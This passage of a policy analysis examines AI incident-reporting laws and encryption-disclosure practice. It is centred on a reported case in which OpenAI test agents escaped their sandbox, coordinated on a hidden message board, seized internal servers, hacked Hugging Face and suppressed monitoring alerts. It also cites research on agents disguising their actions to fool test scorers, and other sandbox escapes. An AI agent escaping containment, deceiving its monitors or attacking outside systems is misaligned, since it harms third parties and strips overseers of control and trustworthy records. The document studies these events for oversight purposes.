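OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had found it eight days earlier. At GM and Boeing, too, one group of employees held evidence that another group needed.

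When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. It had already hired forensic specialists and told the police, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that someone would trace the attack. OpenAI's admission five days later is therefore weak evidence that developers will report such events voluntarily. According to Mission Local, Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

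### Which incidents developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the three laws define the term identically, and it applies that definition to the break-in.

| Reportable incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
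|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No, because the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

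The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains what makes a risk catastrophic. The model must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face agents behaved much as the law's drafters feared, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack and evading OpenAI's control, but they did not do enough damage to meet the definition.

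Only the deception category could have applied, and an incident must meet all of its conditions. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions to cheat on its test. But the agents may have used every means available without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably did not excuse OpenAI, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding this kind of safety test altogether, but the exception is worded more narrowly. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the break-in caused little financial damage and no injuries.

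They wrote in July, and evidence published on August 26 strengthens the case for deception. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied had shown clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, agents had successfully disguised actions, though only on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated reasoning was about fooling the program that scored the test, never about fooling people. OpenAI could argue that cheating an automated scorer is not the same as evading its monitoring. A regulator could reply that a falsified record misleads whoever reads it.

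OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. That description would make it awkward for the company to argue that the break-in revealed no increase in risk, although the law requires evidence of *catastrophic* risk, which is a higher standard.

California's officials had reached their view before the researchers' findings about disguised actions came out on August 26. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI had described the agents' message boards at a security conference a few days before the hearing. Arnold and Llerena criticize the law because a developer or official may need to investigate an incident to find out whether it is reportable, even though the report is meant to prompt an investigation.

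### Deadlines, secrecy and fines

A California developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's deadline is 72 hours.

The report can be very short. The California law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law does not require test results, logs or an explanation of the cause. The state may share a report with the legislature, the governor, other agencies and the federal government, but the public cannot get it through a public records request. Starting in 2027, the public will see only a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

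California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company with $500 million in revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An earlier draft of SB 53 was tougher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns:

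- They limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They allowed developers to keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his previous bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that its design allows for updates as threats change.

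### Models that never leave the company

Most AI regulation takes effect when a company releases a model. SB 53, for example, requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so it was not going to require one for the research model behind most of the break-in.

SB 53 does have some rules on internal deployment. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office receives the company's conclusions without the data behind them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty like this gives developers a reason to assess less unless there are minimum requirements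 for the assessments.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in such rules, one of which is unclear scope. California and New York both cover models that a company uses "extensively" inside the business, but neither defines the word. A developer could therefore call a model a research project even if it writes much of the company's code.

Another is timing. A product has a release date, but a company can retrain an internal model, connect it to new tools or give it more access at any time. Neither state specifies which changes require an updated disclosure between reports. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first message an agent left for others, on May 12, and the July 19 alert that exposed the break-in, so the whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

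Officials still cannot find out independently which internal models exist or what they do. Internal models usually don't attract the customer complaints, researcher tests and competitor scrutiny that models on the market do. Hugging Face provided outside information in July only because the agents had attacked it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work inside the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

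European rules go further on incident reporting. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, and Kwon and Casper find that this duty applies throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice that explains how to comply. The version published in July 2025 specifically mentions cyberattacks and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit that description. But the Act did not allow the European Commission to fine companies for breaking these rules until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the break-in.

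The EU's rules also have gaps. Companies must write a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market, but the main document covering a purely internal model is a general safety framework. The company also decides whether a change to a model is big enough to require a new assessment. The AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and a developer might claim that exemption for a prototype. Even so, the EU may learn about some American incidents before American officials do. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the EU share such information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

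### An inquiry on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the break-in, though no law required it to. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI. They took no payment, spent a total of six days at the company, and received more than a thousand unedited records of what agents had done.

OpenAI limited the researchers to events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first signs in May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own computers. The researchers also could not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked or the extent of its security failures. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report beyond a general description of the terms. The researchers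 wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The report is good evidence about the agents, and better than officials could have obtained under SB 53, but it reveals much less about the people at OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but said it hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organization, including what the company knew and when. A regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next test would need that information most.

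The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. In May 2026, before the break-in, METR had published a review of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared a good deal of private information, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escaping from sandboxes and trying to cover their tracks. Voluntary cooperation can therefore find serious problems early, but a company can withdraw at any time.

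### Tens of thousands of incidents

Other developers soon disclosed incidents too. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that the models had internet access by mistake and judged that they had recklessly discounted signs that the targets were real. Meta disclosed a similar incident. On September 16, OpenAI announced six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

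Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Mills's unnamed sources listed escapes from sandboxes, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitoring.

The number is less alarming than it sounds because it includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehavior can produce many incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But a low rate is only partly reassuring, because the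 Hugging Face break-in also came from a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these incidents matter. KQED noted in July that other developers' silence did not prove that their models had behaved better. A silent company might have had no escapes, missed those that happened, or chosen not to disclose them, and SB 53 does not require it to reveal which.

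### Holding a developer to its own promises

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised in its May framework to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings.

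OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work, and that the new framework explained how its practices matched legal requirements. OpenAI did publish assessments under the older framework, and based on them it put Astra in the highest category for hacking ability. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face break-in had made most urgent.

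The ratings are missing from OpenAI's published reports, which anyone can check. It is less clear whether this breaks the law, because OpenAI might have made the ratings privately, and a court would have to decide whether the framework required it to publish them. If the Midas Project is right about all three releases, OpenAI faces a maximum fine of $3 million. The dispute also shows a problem with making voluntary promises binding, since developers write the frameworks themselves and a company that fears such complaints can promise less next time.

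### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, a month after admitting its role in the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents while the models are still in training or testing. It would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise that organization's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

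OpenAI's request for more regulation drew the same suspicion as Anthropic's warnings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports an expert's view that the new rules could help OpenAI keep its lead by raising its competitors' costs. OpenAI says its new safeguards have been expensive and have delayed its research.

If the monitoring rule kept the existing revenue threshold, it would exempt small startups but could still hurt a mid-sized competitor, such as one with revenue of $600 million. OpenAI has already paid for many of these safeguards, so a law that required them of its rivals too would cost it little extra.

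There is a stronger case for criticizing OpenAI's proposed definition than its motives. The definition would cover an attack on a company like Hugging Face, but arguably not agents using a secret message board or taking over the developer's own servers. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and June and found that agents had taken over an internal server on July 5, both before the break-in at Hugging Face.

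### What lawsuits and subpoenas could bring out

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the break-in and sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. The state says OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that the company has been open about the incident.

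At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued first, in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. In its complaint, the office claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", the standard phrase for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. To prove that OpenAI suppressed warnings, Florida will probably need the warnings themselves.

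Discovery, which exposed the tobacco companies' files, could supply them. In the California case, it could also fill many of the gaps left by OpenAI's reports and the outside inquiry.

| Unanswered question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Who learned in late May that agents had reached the internet? | Messages and reports from the team that saw it |
| Why did the hacking test continue after June 27? | The on-call staff's notes and OpenAI's rules for stopping a test |
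| Did anyone object when tests resumed on July 7? | Approvals and written objections |
| How often had agents escaped before? | Monitoring alerts and agents' records from before June 26 |
| Did OpenAI rate its models for loss of control? | Draft and final risk assessments |

The FTC can demand documents without first filing a lawsuit, as it did with Reckitt. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted records of safety incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. By subpoenaing both companies, the FTC can compare their records of similar incidents, which a state suing only OpenAI cannot easily do. But its legal authority here covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it may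 have little interest in a dangerous test if the company never misled anyone about it.

These cases could take years, and privilege claims and protective orders could keep documents from regulators, as they did in the tobacco suits. AI regulators need the documents much sooner, because OpenAI released several new models within four months of the break-in.

Lawsuits may also discourage the disclosures that made them possible. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's admission in October that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report it published a month later. A developer that had the same problems but kept quiet would have given Bonta less to cite. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that voluntary reporting brings more scrutiny to cooperative companies than to secretive ones. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

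### How early should the duty begin?

The strongest argument for narrow reporting triggers is the number of incidents. The EPA budgets about seven staff hours for each notice about a dangerous chemical. At that rate, 30,000 AI incident reports a year would require more than 100 full-time staff, and most of the reports would describe failed attempts in artificial tests. NHTSA overlooked GM's ignition switch defect partly because it had too many complaints and too few people who understood them. The Office of Emergency Services defends SB 53 on similar grounds, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

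Narrow triggers also make it clearer what companies must report, at least when the trigger is a death or an injury. They let engineers concentrate on containing a minor incident instead of reporting it to the state. They were politically achievable, too. Newsom vetoed the broader SB 1047 and signed SB 53 only after lawmakers narrowed it, so insisting on broad triggers in 2025 might have left California with no reporting law.

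If a law requires reports only after deaths or $1 billion in damage, officials will mostly learn about disasters they would hear of anyway. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that would change what officials believe about the risks, such as a model's unexpected ability to hack or a security failure at the company, even if nobody has been hurt. US chemical companies have had to report evidence of danger on this basis since 1977.

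Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by matching the reporting requirements to the incident. Companies could combine less serious incidents in periodic, anonymized reports. After an urgent incident, they could send a brief notice first and the details once it was under control. A state might require prompt notice whenever a model reaches the internet or another company's computers without permission, but only a quarterly count of failed attempts. That would remove most of the 30,000 individual reports and still cover what OpenAI's staff saw in May.

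How much a broader trigger would help depends heavily on the deadline. The table below shows when a report would have been due if the law had covered agents escaping from a sandbox. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11.

| When OpenAI's staff had evidence | Due date with 15 days to report | Due date with 72 hours to report |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26, when a team saw agents reach the internet | About June 10 | About May 29 |
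| June 27, when staff traced an alert to the test | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5, when OpenAI opened a security incident | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | August 4 | July 23 |

A report would have been due before the break-in under California's 15-day deadline only if the May evidence had triggered it, while the evidence from June 27 or July 5 would have been early enough under New York's 72-hour deadline. The law would also have to specify whose knowledge triggers the duty to report. OpenAI's leaders apparently did not understand the problem in early July, so if the 72 hours began only when a senior manager understood it, the report could still have come too late.

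An early report alone would not have stopped the break-in. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports and may pass them on, but it has no power to halt a test. Someone there would have had to see why a message board mattered and then persuade OpenAI to stop the test, even though the company's own on-call staff had looked at the board and let the test continue.

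## Encryption weaknesses found by AI and reported first to the US government

Hugging Face told the public about the July break-in before OpenAI did. In December 2026, the US government warned of a different danger, one with no known victim. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had taken the evidence to federal officials first, and the public still has almost none of it.

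### What the companies disclosed and withheld

Most secure internet connections rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding the factors of a very large number. The two most common methods are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, has therefore approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that use different mathematics.

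On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of these new standards. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption already in use. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, backed the government's push that day.

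The NSA did not name the AI companies or say whether it meant Anthropic's published paper. On Thursday, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the discovery was separate from that paper, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made it. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies confirmed this on Saturday, December 5.

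Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same joint statement, which leaves large gaps.

| Subject | What the companies disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Researchers at each company found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models | Which models, and whether both companies found the same weakness |
| Target | The mathematics behind some encryption in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Which algorithms |
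| Severity | No immediate threat to the public | How much easier an attack has become |
| Method | Nothing | How the attack works |
| Timing | They found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them "promptly" | The exact dates |

Without the dates, outsiders cannot check that the companies reported promptly, because a company could use that word for a delay of three days or three months.

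### Five descriptions of the same danger

Officials and companies described the urgency differently. The NSA issued a calmer statement on December 2 with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the NCSC's advice, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) summarizes NIST's statement.

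| Who | How serious | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA alone | A "significant threat", together with quantum computing | Operators of classified and military systems should "immediately accelerate" the switch |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Industry and government should upgrade quickly |
| NCSC | A real discovery but no immediate threat | Organizations with sensitive data should speed up, and most others should take "a measured approach" |
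| NIST | Still confident in its post-quantum standards | Organizations should aggressively speed up their planned switch |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Follow the NSA's steps; the companies will switch their own systems by mid-2027 |

These descriptions can all be true. An attack that only a wealthy government could afford to make on a few valuable targets would not be widespread. The NSA wrote its stronger warning for the people who run such targets. It also said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet may still expose information encrypted today.

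The word "immediately" still caused confusion. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the NSA's steps would take months or years, starting with a list of where each system uses encryption. Some steps must happen in order. It warns that operators who try to finish the steps immediately, instead of just starting them, will cause outages.

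### What outsiders can infer

Some experts tried to work out which algorithms were affected from the NSA's technical guidance, which told operators to look for several algorithms the agency has not approved, including elliptic curves other than two large ones. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded that the widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier later added to his blog that a reliable source had told him one of these curves was broken.

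The guidance is weak evidence by itself. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) explains that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving one off its list does not mean the algorithm is insecure. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that none of the flagged algorithms was approved for national security systems anyway. New purchases for those systems must use post-quantum cryptography from January 1, which gave the NSA another reason to issue guidance in December.

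Even if Schneier's source is right, "broken" can mean several things. Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack on it is substantially faster than its designers intended. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve with ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. The table shows how long different attacks would take on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

| Steps needed | Time |
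|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About two weeks |

A cryptographer could call an elliptic curve broken if an attack took 2^100 steps, though nobody could carry it out. An attack that took 2^80 steps would be an emergency for any government with a rival that owned a machine able to run it. Neither the companies nor the government has said how many steps the newly discovered attack takes, and the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to say whether it requires a quantum computer.

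According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA used in online finance. Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Their view is only mildly reassuring, since most experts had not seen the findings.

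Financial markets add little evidence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity companies' shares rose. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve to authorize payments, so its fall fits Valsorda's theory, but traders were reading the same blog posts and rumors as everyone else. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had said that he had been briefed and that people should assume RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) records that he soon softened this warning and advised people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

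### Why two discoveries make the claim more credible

Two companies are less likely to both be wrong about a mathematical result than either is alone. If each has a 10% chance of mistakenly believing it has found a weakness, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. The chance would be higher if their models had learned the same error from a published paper. If the companies found the same weakness, each result also supports the other, but they have not said that they did.

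The companies' agreement is less useful as evidence of how dangerous the weakness is. Both benefit if people believe their models can do remarkable mathematics, and both want to avoid limits on their research. In their joint statement, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They therefore had reason to present the discovery as important and the immediate danger as small.

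Better evidence comes from people who don't have this shared interest and from actions that don't serve it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse called the discovery "new" and "valid". The NCSC learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation may not be fully independent. The companies are also moving up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, an expensive step they would be unlikely to take if they thought the weakness was trivial.

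### The case for secrecy

An attacker can exploit a published method at once, while defenders may need years to replace encryption built into websites, cars and medical devices. Some hardware can't accept new encryption. Even naming the vulnerable algorithm could help attackers by showing them where to direct a capable AI model.

Secrecy also harms the public less here than in many other cases, because officials could tell people what to do without revealing the attack. R Street Institute notes that the steps are the same no matter how urgent the discovery makes them. By contrast, a patient who knows only that some unnamed drug is dangerous can do nothing useful with that knowledge.

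But two separate discoveries also suggest that the secret will not last, so secrecy helps defenders only if they use the time it gives them. Suppose five other groups each have an independent 20% chance of finding the weakness in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67% within a year and 89% within two.

This is reporting without publication, and it worked better than the reporting duty in state AI laws did after the Hugging Face break-in. Officials received evidence of a danger before anyone was known to have suffered harm, and they acted on it. The case is weaker evidence that companies will report voluntarily in other cases, because neither company had caused the weakness and reporting it made their models look impressive. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model it is about to sell has much more to lose by reporting it.

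### What joint control of disclosure costs

The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and the agencies consulted the companies before concluding that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Few of the public statements are therefore independent judgments. Both sides also had reasons to be reassuring, since the government wanted to calm markets and promote American AI, and the companies wanted to continue their research.

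Anthropic published its lattice research, the attack on post-quantum standards, after sharing the results with outside cryptographers and the government. Anyone could then examine the mathematics, and independent experts concluded within days that the attack was interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know about the secret findings, by contrast, have promised not to talk and could lose access if they do.

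The secrecy makes it harder for defenders to set priorities. A hospital with money to upgrade half its equipment this year would want to know which half is most exposed. For systems that cannot switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a temporary measure. Fear could also lead organizations to rush the switch, which Soghoian warns could take important systems offline.

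The companies could have revealed a little more at low risk. They could have published a hash of their findings, as Anthropic did for the software flaws found by Claude Mythos, so that outsiders could later confirm what the companies had known by December 5. They could also have promised to publish the details by a certain date, or asked several outside cryptographers to state how practical the attack is without describing it.

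### Who in government can judge the evidence

A mathematical attack is unusually easy for officials to verify. If a company claims that it can break a kind of encryption in fewer steps, government mathematicians can check the proof or try the attack on a smaller version of the problem. They do not have to trust the company's account of its tests, whereas aviation officials often had to trust Boeing's.

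The NSA has the expertise, and says it employs more mathematicians than any other American organization. But it has a conflict of interest, because the same weakness that endangers American secrets could help it read foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian argues that the procedure favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

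NIST would be a more natural adviser to the public, but NIST (2026) issued only a short statement on December 3. According to Soghoian, the statement named no algorithms and apparently discussed only Anthropic's published research. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption.

Officials need people who can test AI models, because checking the mathematics does not show what the models might find next, whether thieves could steal them, or whether their safeguards would stop a customer from repeating the discovery. The United States has a testing center for this, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department.

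CAISSI's independence is in doubt. In November the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The White House has a legitimate reason to want test results quickly, especially when a discovery affects national security. But it also wants American AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, so it may not welcome a result that would delay a release.

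An informal reporting line makes interference with test results harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for what, though it does not prove that anyone has changed a result. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring CAISSI to send its findings to a congressional committee when it sends them to the White House, confidentially if necessary.

### Three federal proposals

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would give officials more power to obtain such evidence themselves. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

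| Proposal | Main difference | Would it have revealed the encryption findings? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards; the July version relied on licensed private verifiers | Possibly, if a verifier examined unreleased models |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Perhaps not until a company applied to release the model |
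| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies | Probably, if evaluators could see the results of internal tests |

The FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards makes it flexible, which is useful because nobody could have written a detailed standard for an unknown attack on encryption. But a regulator that wanted to block a model would have no fixed rule to cite, and would have to argue that the model was dangerous when the company had more evidence. Private verifiers, if the bill still relies on them, could also be too lenient.

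Under the MONITOR Act, a company that withheld evidence would risk losing approval, much as a drug company does. The main objection is that release can be too late to require approval. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found the weaknesses before release, and a company could keep using such a model internally without applying to sell it. Approval could also delay useful products and might burden small developers most.

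The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to solving the information problem. Under it, an evaluator inside OpenAI or Anthropic could have recorded when researchers found the weaknesses and how long the company took to report them. Evaluators would work for the government, unlike Boeing's authorized representatives.

Regulatory capture through expertise would still be a risk. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but it would also spread knowledge of trade secrets and dangerous findings. Companies could reasonably object that every additional person who knows how to attack widely used encryption is another person a foreign government could bribe. Evaluators would also need enough expertise to recognize an important result, but companies can pay the same experts far more.

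The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than a mathematical discovery that harms nobody until someone uses it. Another provision would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Supporters could argue that a limit would give defenders time to replace weak encryption, while opponents could reply that foreign developers would keep advancing their models.

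Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, these measures would begin in mid-2028, about a year after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own encryption.
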